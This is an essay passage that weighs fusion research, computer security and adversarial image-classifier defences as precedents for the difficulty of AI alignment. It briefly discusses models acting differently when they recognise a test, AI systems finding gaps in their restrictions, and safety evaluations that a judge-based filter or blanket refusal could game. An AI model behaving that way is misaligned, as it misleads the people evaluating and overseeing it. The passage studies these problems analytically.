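| 2027 (projected) | SPARC | about 6 × 10²¹ |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Fusion research made rapid progress between 1969 and 1995, when the best value rose almost 40,000-fold, doubling about every twenty months. No tokamak has beaten TFTR's result since, partly because nobody finished a machine built to beat it. JET's last two campaigns with deuterium and tritium tested long pulses and prepared for ITER, its much larger international successor in France. They released 59 and then 69 MJ of fusion energy, each a record, but at gains of 0.33 and 0.37, well below the 0.63 JET reached in 1997.

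NIF's progress came later and more suddenly. NIF had aimed for a gain above 1 since 2009, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026). Its best gain was 0.01 in 2013 and 0.03 in 2017, before a shot in August 2021 reached 0.69. The gain first exceeded 1 in December 2022, then rose to 2.36 in February 2024 and 4.13 in April 2025, when 2.08 MJ of laser energy released 8.6 MJ.

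A change to the capsule accounts for much of the latest improvement. Its carbon shell contains a little tungsten, which keeps the fuel from heating too early. In the old design, the tungsten sat in a layer with sharp edges, and simulations suggested that these edges helped mix shell material into the fuel. In the new design, the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually across the layer. The new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old one, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026).

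The next magnetic test will probably come from SPARC, a tokamak that the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. Its designers aim for a scientific gain above 10. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, wrote in August that SPARC would start operating in the coming months. Shankland reports that outside reviewers worried only about whether the company could build the magnets, and that it has now tested 13 of the main ones. Shankland works for the company, but others will be able to check any claim of a gain above 1. ITER received the last module of its central magnet in late 2025. Wurzel and Hsu note that both projects have fallen behind their schedules of a few years ago.

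Other private results are much further from a power station. On 8 October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion announced that it had heated a plasma past 1 keV, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). Tokamaks had passed that temperature by 1976. The result is still an advance for General Fusion, which squeezes its plasma mechanically. The best experiment in an earlier campaign made the plasma nearly 200 times denser but hardly any hotter, because heat leaked out faster than the walls closed in.

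Another company, Fuse, reported the highest neutron yield of any private fusion firm, 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot (Proctor, 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Even if every neutron came from a deuterium-tritium reaction, the shot released less than 4 joules of fusion energy, about two million times less than NIF's best. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico in August, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

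### Dates that came with a price

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference by predicting that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Two years later, ZETA's triple product was about three million times too low for ignition. Bhabha's prediction missed its date, as did Simon's forecast about chess.

The best-known American forecast is harder to score because its dates depended on funding. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for magnetic fusion with five possible budgets. The plan projected a demonstration power station in 1990 under the largest budget, which the planners considered the most that the field could usefully spend, and in 1993, 1998 or 2005 under smaller ones. The smallest budget had no date because the planners thought that fusion might never produce a practical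 power station at that level of spending.

The United States didn't keep to any of the budgets that came with a target date. Spending rose for a few years, then fell in real terms, and by the 1990s it was below the lowest budget level, which had no target date. Fusion's supporters often share a chart of this history. One version puts the lowest level at $1 billion a year in 2012 dollars, but the original figure of $200 million in 1978 dollars is equivalent to less than $800 million. Spending still fell below the corrected level.

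The charge that fusion researchers broke their promises is partly unfair, because each date they gave depended on a level of funding that nobody provided. Lack of funding could also explain the long pause in the tokamak record, since progress was fast while governments were opening new machines and slowed when they stopped.

But this doesn't show that the planners' dates were right. In 1976 the best triple product was still only about 1/900 of the minimum for ignition, and the planners were estimating the cost of problems they hadn't met yet. The government fully funded NIF, and it still didn't reach its 2009 goal until 2022. In 2013 its gain was about a hundred times too low, because researchers still had to learn how to make the capsule implode cleanly after the lasers were built.

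A shortage of money did cause a later delay at the same machine. High-yield shots throw debris at the final optics and damage them in ways that operators hadn't seen before. According to *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), a presentation by NIF's director, engineers understand the damage and have shown that they can fix it, but maintenance funding came late, so the laboratory temporarily cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ. An upgrade that should raise yields above 30 MJ is due in 2032 if its funding arrives.

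Private investors are now running a partial test of the funding explanation. They have put $14.2 billion into fusion since 2021 (Marshall, 2026, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*). About 71% of fusion companies expect to supply commercial power during the 2030s, according to Realtid's *Rekordår för fusion*. Helion, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman backs, has a binding contract to supply Microsoft with at least 50 megawatts by 2028 and faces penalties if it is late. But success wouldn't prove the 1976 plan right, because SPARC depends on magnets made from high-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered only in 1986.

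Underfunding probably explains a good part of the delay, especially after 1995, but fusion was also unusually hard. Yudkowsky thinks extra money for alignment would mostly produce noise. Anyone who agrees with him can't use underfunding as the feature that fusion and alignment share, so their comparison depends on technical difficulty explaining the delay.

### Problems behind the problems

Pessimists could find some support in fusion's technical history. *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* describes how the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz tried magnetic fusion in 1939, returned to it in the 1950s and gave it up in 1963. Instabilities kept letting plasmas escape their magnetic fields, and Kantrowitz expected a second set to appear once researchers had suppressed the first. By his account, when he asked the theorist Marshall Rosenbluth about this, Rosenbluth answered that they would deal with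 the second set after solving the first.

Kantrowitz thought Rosenbluth's approach was unreasonable, but the field followed it anyway and has had some success after six decades. In 2022 a Chinese tokamak held a plasma for 17 minutes, though it did not produce net energy. Kantrowitz was right to expect more problems, but they were not a good reason to stop.

More of these problems have appeared since. A reactor's walls must survive the neutrons that carry most of its energy, and Jacobs, in *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*, calls materials the most intractable remaining obstacle. NIF's operators are having to harden equipment against the radiation from their own successful shots, according to the laboratory's annual report (LLNL, 2026). NIF achieved ignition ten times in just under three years, whereas a laser power station would need to do it five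 to twenty times a second.

Some alignment researchers expect something similar. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still on "easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, expects many things to start failing once models are superhuman. If they are right, today's methods could succeed completely on today's models and still leave the harder problems unsolved.

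Rosenbluth's policy of tackling problems in order was sensible for fusion. An unexpected instability could end an experiment or at worst damage a machine, and physicists could build another. The same policy would be reckless for alignment if the later problems did not appear until the first critical try.

A successful experiment also needs much more work to become a product. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important requirements, along with cost and public acceptance. They note that most private companies have chosen designs with weaker results because those designs might be cheaper to build. Similarly, an alignment method could work in a laboratory but slow a model down too much, or cost too much, for competing companies to adopt it. Utilities can build other kinds of power plants if fusion is too expensive, but companies that find alignment too expensive may build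 the AI without it.

### Does alignment have a triple product?

Lawson gave fusion researchers an advantage at the start by working out roughly what conditions they needed, decades before anyone could create them.

A high triple product can mislead if the temperature is wrong, because temperature can't be traded against the other two quantities. TFTR's record shot of 1995 had a scientific gain of only 0.16, a quarter of what JET reached two years later with a lower triple product. Wurzel and Hsu also warn that advocates of a design sometimes overstate its triple product by using the pulse length instead of the energy confinement time.

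The triple product stops working as a measure of progress once laser fusion fuel ignites. NIF's shot of August 2021 released about 25 times as much energy as its best shot of 2017, yet its triple product was slightly lower. The burning fuel became much hotter but blew apart sooner, which shortened the confinement time τ. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's triple-product series there and track its gain instead.

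Alignment researchers measure many things, such as how often a model deceives its users in a test, but they have no equivalent of fusion's triple product. No theory connects a score on today's models to the behaviour of a system far more capable than its makers, so nobody can say what score would be enough. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that fusion researchers don't have with plasma.

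Even a good measure could fail as the triple product did, by tracking progress well until the system enters a new regime. Fusion researchers could cope with that because they could still measure the energy coming out. If a superintelligent system's behaviour no longer matched its test scores, its developers might find out only from the damage.

Fusion's timetable is discouraging for alignment because fusion researchers worked with known physics, had a number to raise and could survive their failures, yet still needed 67 years to get from Lawson's calculation to a scientific gain above 1. But years are a poor unit for comparing the two fields, because a fusion researcher may wait decades for the next machine, whereas an alignment researcher can often train a small model, test it and try again within days. A decade of alignment research could include far more experiments than fusion research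 did in half a century, although all of them would be on models weak enough to experiment on safely.

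## Records of deployed software: why computer security stays unfinished

Computer security engineers work against people who study each new defence and look for a way around it, while fusion researchers contend with laws of physics that don't change when the machines improve. Alignment pessimists cite security much more often than fusion. Yudkowsky made a detailed case for comparing alignment to security in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist who doubts that security needs to be a subject of its own.

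### Rare flaws and the people who look for them

Programmers already try to stop computers from crashing, so the philanthropist asks why keeping intruders out should be any harder. The professional answers with some arithmetic. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input causes trouble is

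10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

The inputs that trigger a flaw can be so rare that a computer receiving a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may still find one, because they don't choose inputs at random. Engineers have good methods for containing accidents, such as dividing a system into modules so that an error in one doesn't spread to the rest. But LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* points out that this approach assumes errors are unintentional.

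Yudkowsky thinks any process that selects strongly for rare outcomes can cause trouble, even without a hostile attacker, because it can reach parts of the system's behaviour that the designer never imagined. He extends this argument to alignment, since an AI system that searches hard for ways to achieve a goal could find a gap in its restrictions without any ill will. Whether models in training do this is a separate question.

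### The password file

Yudkowsky takes the term "security mindset" from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. It means the habit of designing a system so that an intelligent attacker has nothing to exploit, instead of blocking known attacks one by one. He calls the easier habit of imagining attacks and blocking each of them "ordinary paranoia". His example is a computer that has to check its users' passwords:

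1. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the password file, and hides it in a protected part of the disk. This works only if nobody can get around the protection, and the special code that provides it may have bugs of its own.
2. Encrypting the file doesn't remove the problem. The computer must be able to decrypt the passwords to check them, so the key is somewhere on the machine too.
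3. The programmer could hide the key in another place, encrypt it with a further key, and continue up to seven keys. But an attacker who has stolen the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and the same trick will yield the others.
4. Someone with security mindset stores no passwords at all. The computer keeps only a hash of each one, the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, it hashes what they type and compares the results. A thief who reads the file learns nothing that the computer would accept as a password.
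5. Hashing still leaves weak passwords exposed, because a thief can hash a list of common ones and look for matches. So the designer adds a salt, a random value that differs for each user, before hashing.

Without a salt, a thief with a list of a million common passwords can hash each one once and compare the results with every account in the file. If each of ten million accounts has its own salt, the thief has to hash the whole list again for each account, which takes 10¹³ hashes instead of 10⁶.

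Hashing the passwords removes the need to assume that nobody can read the password file. Hiding or encrypting the file only makes it harder to read. Yudkowsky would still hide it as a second defence, but he wants one main defence that should hold on its own. He thinks that if someone applied twenty amateur codes in sequence, hoping that at least one was good, an intern at the US National Security Agency could break the result in an afternoon.

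He applies the same rule to AI, arguing that developers who worry that a system might improve itself overnight should make it pause for a programmer's approval after a fixed amount of improvement, so that safety doesn't depend on guessing how fast it could improve. According to *AI safety mindset*, people too often skip this kind of thinking. For example, those who propose controlling superintelligences by setting them against one another rarely ask, unless prompted, how the systems might defeat the plan.

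This is good advice for designing a login page, but it is harder to follow with a trained network. Hashing works only if the designer knows exactly what the login program does with a password, and AI developers don't know their models that precisely.

### Twenty years of the same report

In *Security Mindset*, a 2022 post, a security professional who had attacked and defended computer systems since 2000 drew a similar lesson from testing one organisation's systems every year. Each test found the same flaw, cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant code on a web page that then runs in other visitors' browsers. The developers kept writing more complicated filters to catch the attack in the latest report, but a new variation always got through. The proper fix is to encode what users submit before displaying it, so that browsers treat it as text rather than code.

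After about a decade of this, the author started looking for fixes that would make it impossible for developers to introduce a given type of flaw. Such fixes existed for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. Attackers can use the remaining 20%, so eliminating most of the problem is less of a success in security than it would be in most fields. The 80% figure is one person's rough estimate and shouldn't carry much weight by itself.

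The post calls alignment probably several orders of magnitude harder than software security, for two main reasons. The industry needed many examples of cross-site scripting before people understood how to fix it correctly, while alignment researchers may not survive the first real serious failure. Many of the lasting security fixes also work by taking abilities away from programmers, which AI researchers are unlikely to accept. These are good reasons to expect alignment to be harder, but they don't show how much harder, and the author had two decades of experience with security but nothing comparable with alignment.

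Yudkowsky and Soares return to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "A Cursed Problem". They discuss computer security alongside space probes, which engineers can't reach to repair, and nuclear reactors, where a reaction can escalate faster than the operators can respond. Computer security illustrates the need for a defence that holds in every strange case an intelligent opponent might find. Kraus grants that such comparisons are informative but thinks they can mislead about a technology with no clear precedent, and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares admit some comparisons make alignment look easier.

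### Why defenders fall behind

Lecture notes from MIT describe the defender's position as a disadvantage. The goal is to stop every possible adversary, and the defender has limited resources, other priorities and users who want convenience. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated the imbalance with a calculation in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Here is a version of it. Suppose a large program has a million flaws, and it takes a billion hours of testing on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find

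10⁶ × 10³ / 10⁹ = 1 flaw

A defender who tests for 100 million hours will find about 100,000 flaws, or a tenth of the total. The defender has done 100,000 times as much work as the attacker, but there is still a 90% chance that the flaw the attacker found is unfixed.

If defenders have closed a share p of the flaws and attackers find k of them independently, the chance that all k are already closed is pᵏ. With 99% of flaws closed and 100 attackers who have found one each, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This formula understates the defenders' chances in one respect, because it treats all flaws as equally hard to find. In practice both sides tend to find the easy ones, which helps a defender who looks first.

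A patch closes one hole, but it also shows attackers where the hole was, and they can use it against anyone slow to install the patch. New features also make the defender's work harder because they add code and new ways for the old parts to interact. Schneier argues in *Software Reliability*, a chapter of his book *Secrets and Lies*, that mistakes in implementation are far more common and more serious than mistakes in design. He gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in June 1996. Code reused from the Ariane 4 tried to fit a 64-bit measurement of sideways velocity into a 16-bit space 36.7 seconds after launch. No attacker was involved, but attackers deliberately look for inputs that cause such failures.

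The market doesn't reward much of the effort needed to make software more secure. Buyers can't tell a secure program from an insecure one, so they won't pay extra for security, and a company that delays its product to make it safer may lose to one that doesn't. Customers bear much of the cost of a breach. According to the post *Security Mindset*, the retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. The post also found that support from an organisation's leaders predicted its rate of security defects better than anything else. One employer threatened to fire any developer who closed a report of a flaw without fixing it.

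Experts have known most of this for half a century. In 1970 a US Defense Department task force led by Willis Ware warned about the risks of letting people with different security clearances share a computer. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force described how a user could overwrite part of an operating system that failed to check addresses properly. The study recommended a core that would check every access, small enough to verify completely.

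Two years later Paul Karger and Roger Schell showed the Air Force how to break into Multics, one of the most carefully designed systems of the day. In 2002 they judged that Multics had been more secure than most systems then on sale. It had suffered almost none of the memory errors that Anderson described, partly because its programming language made them hard to write. The industry had written most of its later software in C, where such errors are easy to make. So computer security failed partly because of incentives, much as fusion was delayed partly by a lack of funding.

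### A hundred thousand flaws

Organisations around the world give each publicly reported flaw a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. A rival count the next morning was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams had given a median forecast of about 59,000 for the year and raised it to about 66,000 in June.

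VulnCheck judges that most of the increase comes from people using AI to search for flaws. Some of it comes from changes in record-keeping. Cataloguers have added old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), and more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock.

The total reflects how hard people looked for flaws, so it doesn't show that software became less secure. One July update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433 flaws, 401 of which Google had found itself, while the equivalent update a year earlier fixed 11, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Those flaws were already in the browser before anyone found them, and the update removed them. Fusion researchers can measure how close a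 plasma is to ignition, but security engineers have no comparable measure of how many flaws are left.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the software vulnerabilities people find, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). By this measure, flaws that researchers found with AI look no more dangerous than others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery VulnCheck could attribute to AI, or 1.3%.

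The stable share offers limited reassurance, because the total has doubled and the number of exploited flaws has grown with it. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2026 by mid-November, over 50% more than the 884 it identified in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). As late as July, Business Standard reported no rise in the US government's own list. Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited, because wider access to CVE numbers inflates only the count of published flaws.

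Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigeration. An hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US national database, one of VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded the first attempted attack. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March.

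Developers are struggling to fix flaws as quickly as they are found. Microsoft fixed more than a thousand in November and even more in October, according to Clubic. Microsoft has thousands of engineers to do this work, but many open-source projects have only a few volunteers. Anthropic's Glasswing programme uses the company's models to search important software for flaws. By the time of VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year, Anthropic had announced more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine. VulnCheck's count had risen to 442 by 9 November, Cornelißen reports. These figures don't show how many of the flaws are still unfixed, because maintainers can fix a flaw that never gets a CVE number.

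In January, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended its rewards for reported flaws because AI-generated reports were overwhelming the team. According to Help Net Security, the bottleneck is human capacity, since people still have to verify each flaw and coordinate the repair.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same gap in alignment. They agree that AI could help researchers see what is happening inside a model, but Kraus reports that they don't think spotting a problem gives anyone the means to fix it. The 2026 record supports them, though software maintainers know how to fix most flaws and mainly lack time.

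### What engineers removed for good

People who cite security as a precedent seldom mention where defenders have clearly gained ground. The largest example is memory errors. Suppose a program written in C sets aside space for 64 characters and an attacker sends 80. Unless the program checks the length, the extra 16 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of the next instruction the computer will run. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this. Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of unsafe code before the program runs, and the finished program stops if it tries to write past the end of its space.

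Google began writing new parts of its Android phone software in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Google's Jeff Vander Stoep put them below 20% in *Rust in Android* (2025). He estimated about 0.2 of these flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The method depends on a correct compiler and on programmers taking care in the short sections where Rust lets them switch off its checks. It does not prevent flaws unrelated to memory, such as a program sending a private photo to the wrong person.

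seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, with control over everything else on the machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C do exactly what its specification requires, which also rules out memory errors. Writing the kernel took about two person-years and the proof about twenty, although such proofs should take less work as AI systems get better at writing them.

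Attackers working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, later tried to defeat seL4 on a pilotless Boeing helicopter. They started with full control of one compartment of its mission computer and couldn't break out. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler, but the hardware was a weakness. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that steals secrets by exploiting the way processors run instructions before it is clear they are needed. No proof about the C code could have ruled it out.

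Encryption reverses the attacker's usual advantage, because each extra bit in a key adds almost no work for the defender but doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The US standard of 1977 used 56-bit keys, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a key in 56 hours. The standard's successor, AES, uses keys of at least 128 bits. The 1998 machine would need roughly 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key, and the best attack published in AES's first ten years reduced the work only by a factor of about four.

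Nobody has proved that a faster attack on AES is impossible, so confidence in it rests on the failure of many capable people to find one. AES also depends on the key staying secret, so attackers seldom attack the cipher and instead target the phone or the person at either end.

These successes count against the idea that an intelligent opponent always wins. But they depended on exact specifications. Engineers could state what a program must never do with memory, and Klein's team could write down what a kernel is supposed to do. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Proofs also require people to reason about the system, and a few thousand lines of C are much easier to reason about than billions of trained parameters.

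### Quiet years and fatal ones

Some critics think that security professionals see a biased sample, because the news covers break-ins but not the years without them. Experts also have an incentive to list every danger they can imagine, since they look foolish if they dismiss one that later occurs, while people soon forget a warning that came to nothing. If the critics are right, anyone who takes a base rate from security professionals' stories will expect too many disasters.

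The critics are right that insecure software can still be useful. The internet's main transmission protocol had known weaknesses for nearly two decades without a major attack. Then in September 1996 the online magazine *Phrack* published code that exploited the way computers answered connection requests, and anyone able to compile it could knock most of the roughly 14 million machines on the internet offline. Engineers changed how computers handle these requests, and the internet kept working. Far more people bank and shop online today than in 1996, although the software they use still has many security flaws.

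Pessimists answer that society tolerates insecure software because it can recover from the losses. A comment under *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 essay on problems that allow only one attempt, argues that city police who fail to prevent a robbery can try again the next day, whereas France fell when the Maginot Line, its prewar fortifications against Germany, failed. Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a backup plan doesn't remove the difficulty, because developers who rely on catching a misaligned system early and switching it off have to catch it the first time it matters.

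This answer is right about the stakes, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint about frequency. Defenders need to be much more reliable when a break-in could be fatal, but that doesn't make a break-in more likely.

Companies that could survive a breach bought less protection than engineers knew how to provide, so their security record is a poor guide to what people could achieve if they treated a breach as fatal. Pessimists who cite this record as a precedent have to argue that AI companies will underinvest too. That is quite plausible, since AI companies also compete to release products first, and most of the harm from a disaster would also fall on other people. The record is better evidence of how companies behave under competition than of how hard alignment is.

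The successes are also less encouraging than they look, because almost all of them followed a long series of failures. Programmers suffered decades of memory errors before Google moved Android to safer languages, and the weakness of 56-bit keys helped persuade the US government to choose a stronger cipher. According to MIT's lecture notes, designers can't get the goals, threats and implementation right on the first try, so they have to build something, watch how people attack it and build it again.

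## Controlled tests: a decade of defences for image classifiers

Researchers who defend image classifiers have followed this cycle of building, attacking and rebuilding since about 2013, and most of their defences have failed. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who broke many of them, presented this record to alignment researchers as a warning in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2024). This work is a closer precedent for alignment than ordinary software security because it concerns neural networks. The evidence is also cleaner, since testers can download a defended classifier, attack it and count its mistakes.

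### The cat and the guacamole

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input, often indistinguishable from the original, that a model gets wrong. Carlini showed a photo of a tabby cat that a leading classifier labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini admits that this is no threat to anyone, but it matters because a model that works well on ordinary inputs can still fail badly on inputs someone has chosen to make it fail.

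As with flaws in ordinary software, random changes almost never trigger such failures, but someone looking for them can find them easily. A typical classifier receives a picture as about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a tiny change to any one number moves the classifier's score up or down by one unit. Random changes to all the numbers mostly cancel out, so they move the score by only about 390 units, the square root of 150,000. Changes chosen to push in the same direction move it by 150,000. Real networks are more complicated, but this helps explain why ordinary noise hardly affects them.

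Testing on random inputs can miss the problem completely. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two nested high-dimensional spheres a point lay on. The network made no errors on 10 million random points. But most axes of the boundary it had learned were the wrong length, so it would still misclassify some points on the spheres.

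Researchers therefore report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

Here f is the classifier, x the picture, y its correct label and δ the change. The limit of 8/255 lets each colour value move by about 3% of its range. Nobody can try every δ, so testers use the worst one they can find. The published figure is therefore an upper bound, and a better search can lower it.

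### Defences that failed on re-testing

Carlini counts more than 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years. The researchers had an advantage over most security engineers because they could search a classifier for adversarial examples automatically. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence for images works.

Even so, many researchers published defences that didn't work. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later tests defeated more than 50 defences from leading machine learning venues. The testers often used standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

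In his talk, Carlini re-tested Sabre, a defence that a top computer security conference had accepted that year. Sabre labelled 92% of ordinary pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories. Accuracy on a sample rose to 100% under the developers' own attack. This should have worried them, since attacks are supposed to cause errors. Carlini changed one character in the test and accuracy fell to 5%.

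In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini attacked four successive versions of the Sabre defence. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% for the first three and 4% for the last, below the 10% expected from guessing. Sabre's developers had also reported an impossible result, about 93% accuracy against changes large enough to turn any picture solid grey. GPT-4 spotted this mistake when Carlini gave it a checklist and directed it to the relevant part of the Sabre paper.

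Stanislav Fort agreed with Carlini about the stakes. In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), he points out that people can't write down exactly how they recognise a cat or what they value. They have to convey both to machines indirectly, and the results can look excellent on average while hiding severe failures.

Fort proposed his own defence, which combined a classifier's predictions at several image resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues re-tested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) and cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They had to correct the results in an earlier version of their report because a bug had produced changes to the images ten times larger than the rules allowed.

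### The best results

Carlini also looks at the field's best work, because a long list of broken defences might only show that the field published too many weak papers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests defences with the same set of attacks. The 2018–2020 results below come from the leaderboard as it stood in late 2020. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 figure, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the latest.

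| Year of the defence | Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 75.3% |

The record rose by about 22 points between 2018 and 2020, and Carlini thought at the time that the trend might take it to about 90% by 2024. It rose by only 9 points between 2020 and 2024. In July 2026 Bunzel still gave 75.28% as the best result, and none of the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard was newer than 2024.

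Carlini calls this a plateau, which is a little harsh, because the share of pictures on which the best classifier failed under attack fell by more than a quarter after 2020, from 34% to 25%. The standstill since 2024 may be partly because many researchers in the field have moved on to language models.

The gains in robustness also come with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel's most robust classifier gets 93.6% of them right, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. A company that doesn't expect attacks has little reason to use it.

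Most of the successful defences use adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises a network's average error, L(f(x), y), on a set of examples. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of

max L(f(x + δ), y)

where the maximum is over all the allowed changes δ. Developers approximate it by looking for a harmful change to each training picture and teaching the network to label the changed picture correctly. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, this makes each training step about nine times as expensive.

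Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about how much such methods could achieve. Davis quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that trained networks would keep "weird squiggles", hidden errors that a powerful intelligence could find and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

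The evidence since then partly supports both of them. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a record 74% with a model that took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips, though this is very rough because it extends a trend by a factor of about a billion. More computing power helps, as Christiano expected, but current methods would need an impractical amount of it to match human performance.

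They also found that the test was flawed because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer looked like what their labels said. As a result, people in a small study scored only about 90%, and the researchers' trend levels off near the same figure. Carlini's remark that any five-year-old could solve this problem is therefore an overstatement. The gap between the best classifier and people is about 15 points, not 25.

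Davis finds more hope in an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who looked for pictures that would fool adversarially trained classifiers. Those pictures also changed the answers of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds. This suggests that the training brought the classifiers closer to human vision, and that better methods might succeed where more computing power alone would not.

It still isn't obvious why progress was so slow. Schwinn and colleagues mostly blame bad research habits, especially chasing benchmark scores without rigorous tests. If they are right, alignment researchers could avoid similar delays by testing more carefully. But progress slowed even though the leaderboard has had a demanding common test since 2020, so bad habits explain Sabre better than they explain the plateau. Carlini suggests that the field may have chosen too hard a problem by assuming an attacker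 with complete access to the model.

### Why language models are harder to judge

An image classifier's label is either right or wrong. Carlini asked his audience to imagine a function that equals 1 whenever a language model gives instructions for building a bomb, and 0 otherwise. He doesn't know how to write such a function. Without one, testers can't search automatically for the inputs that make a model fail, and they have to use cruder substitutes for it.

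Automated searches are a weak substitute for human attackers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that people still find failures these searches miss. A defence that survives an automated test may therefore have passed only an easy one. Carlini, who also worked on the paper, expects the history of image defences to repeat, but without anyone being able to establish which of the new defences work.

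Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could use the same judge as a filter and block every answer it considers harmful. The defended system would then get a perfect safety score, even if it let through many harmful answers that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect score, so testers have to measure usefulness as well. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes tests hard to repeat. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

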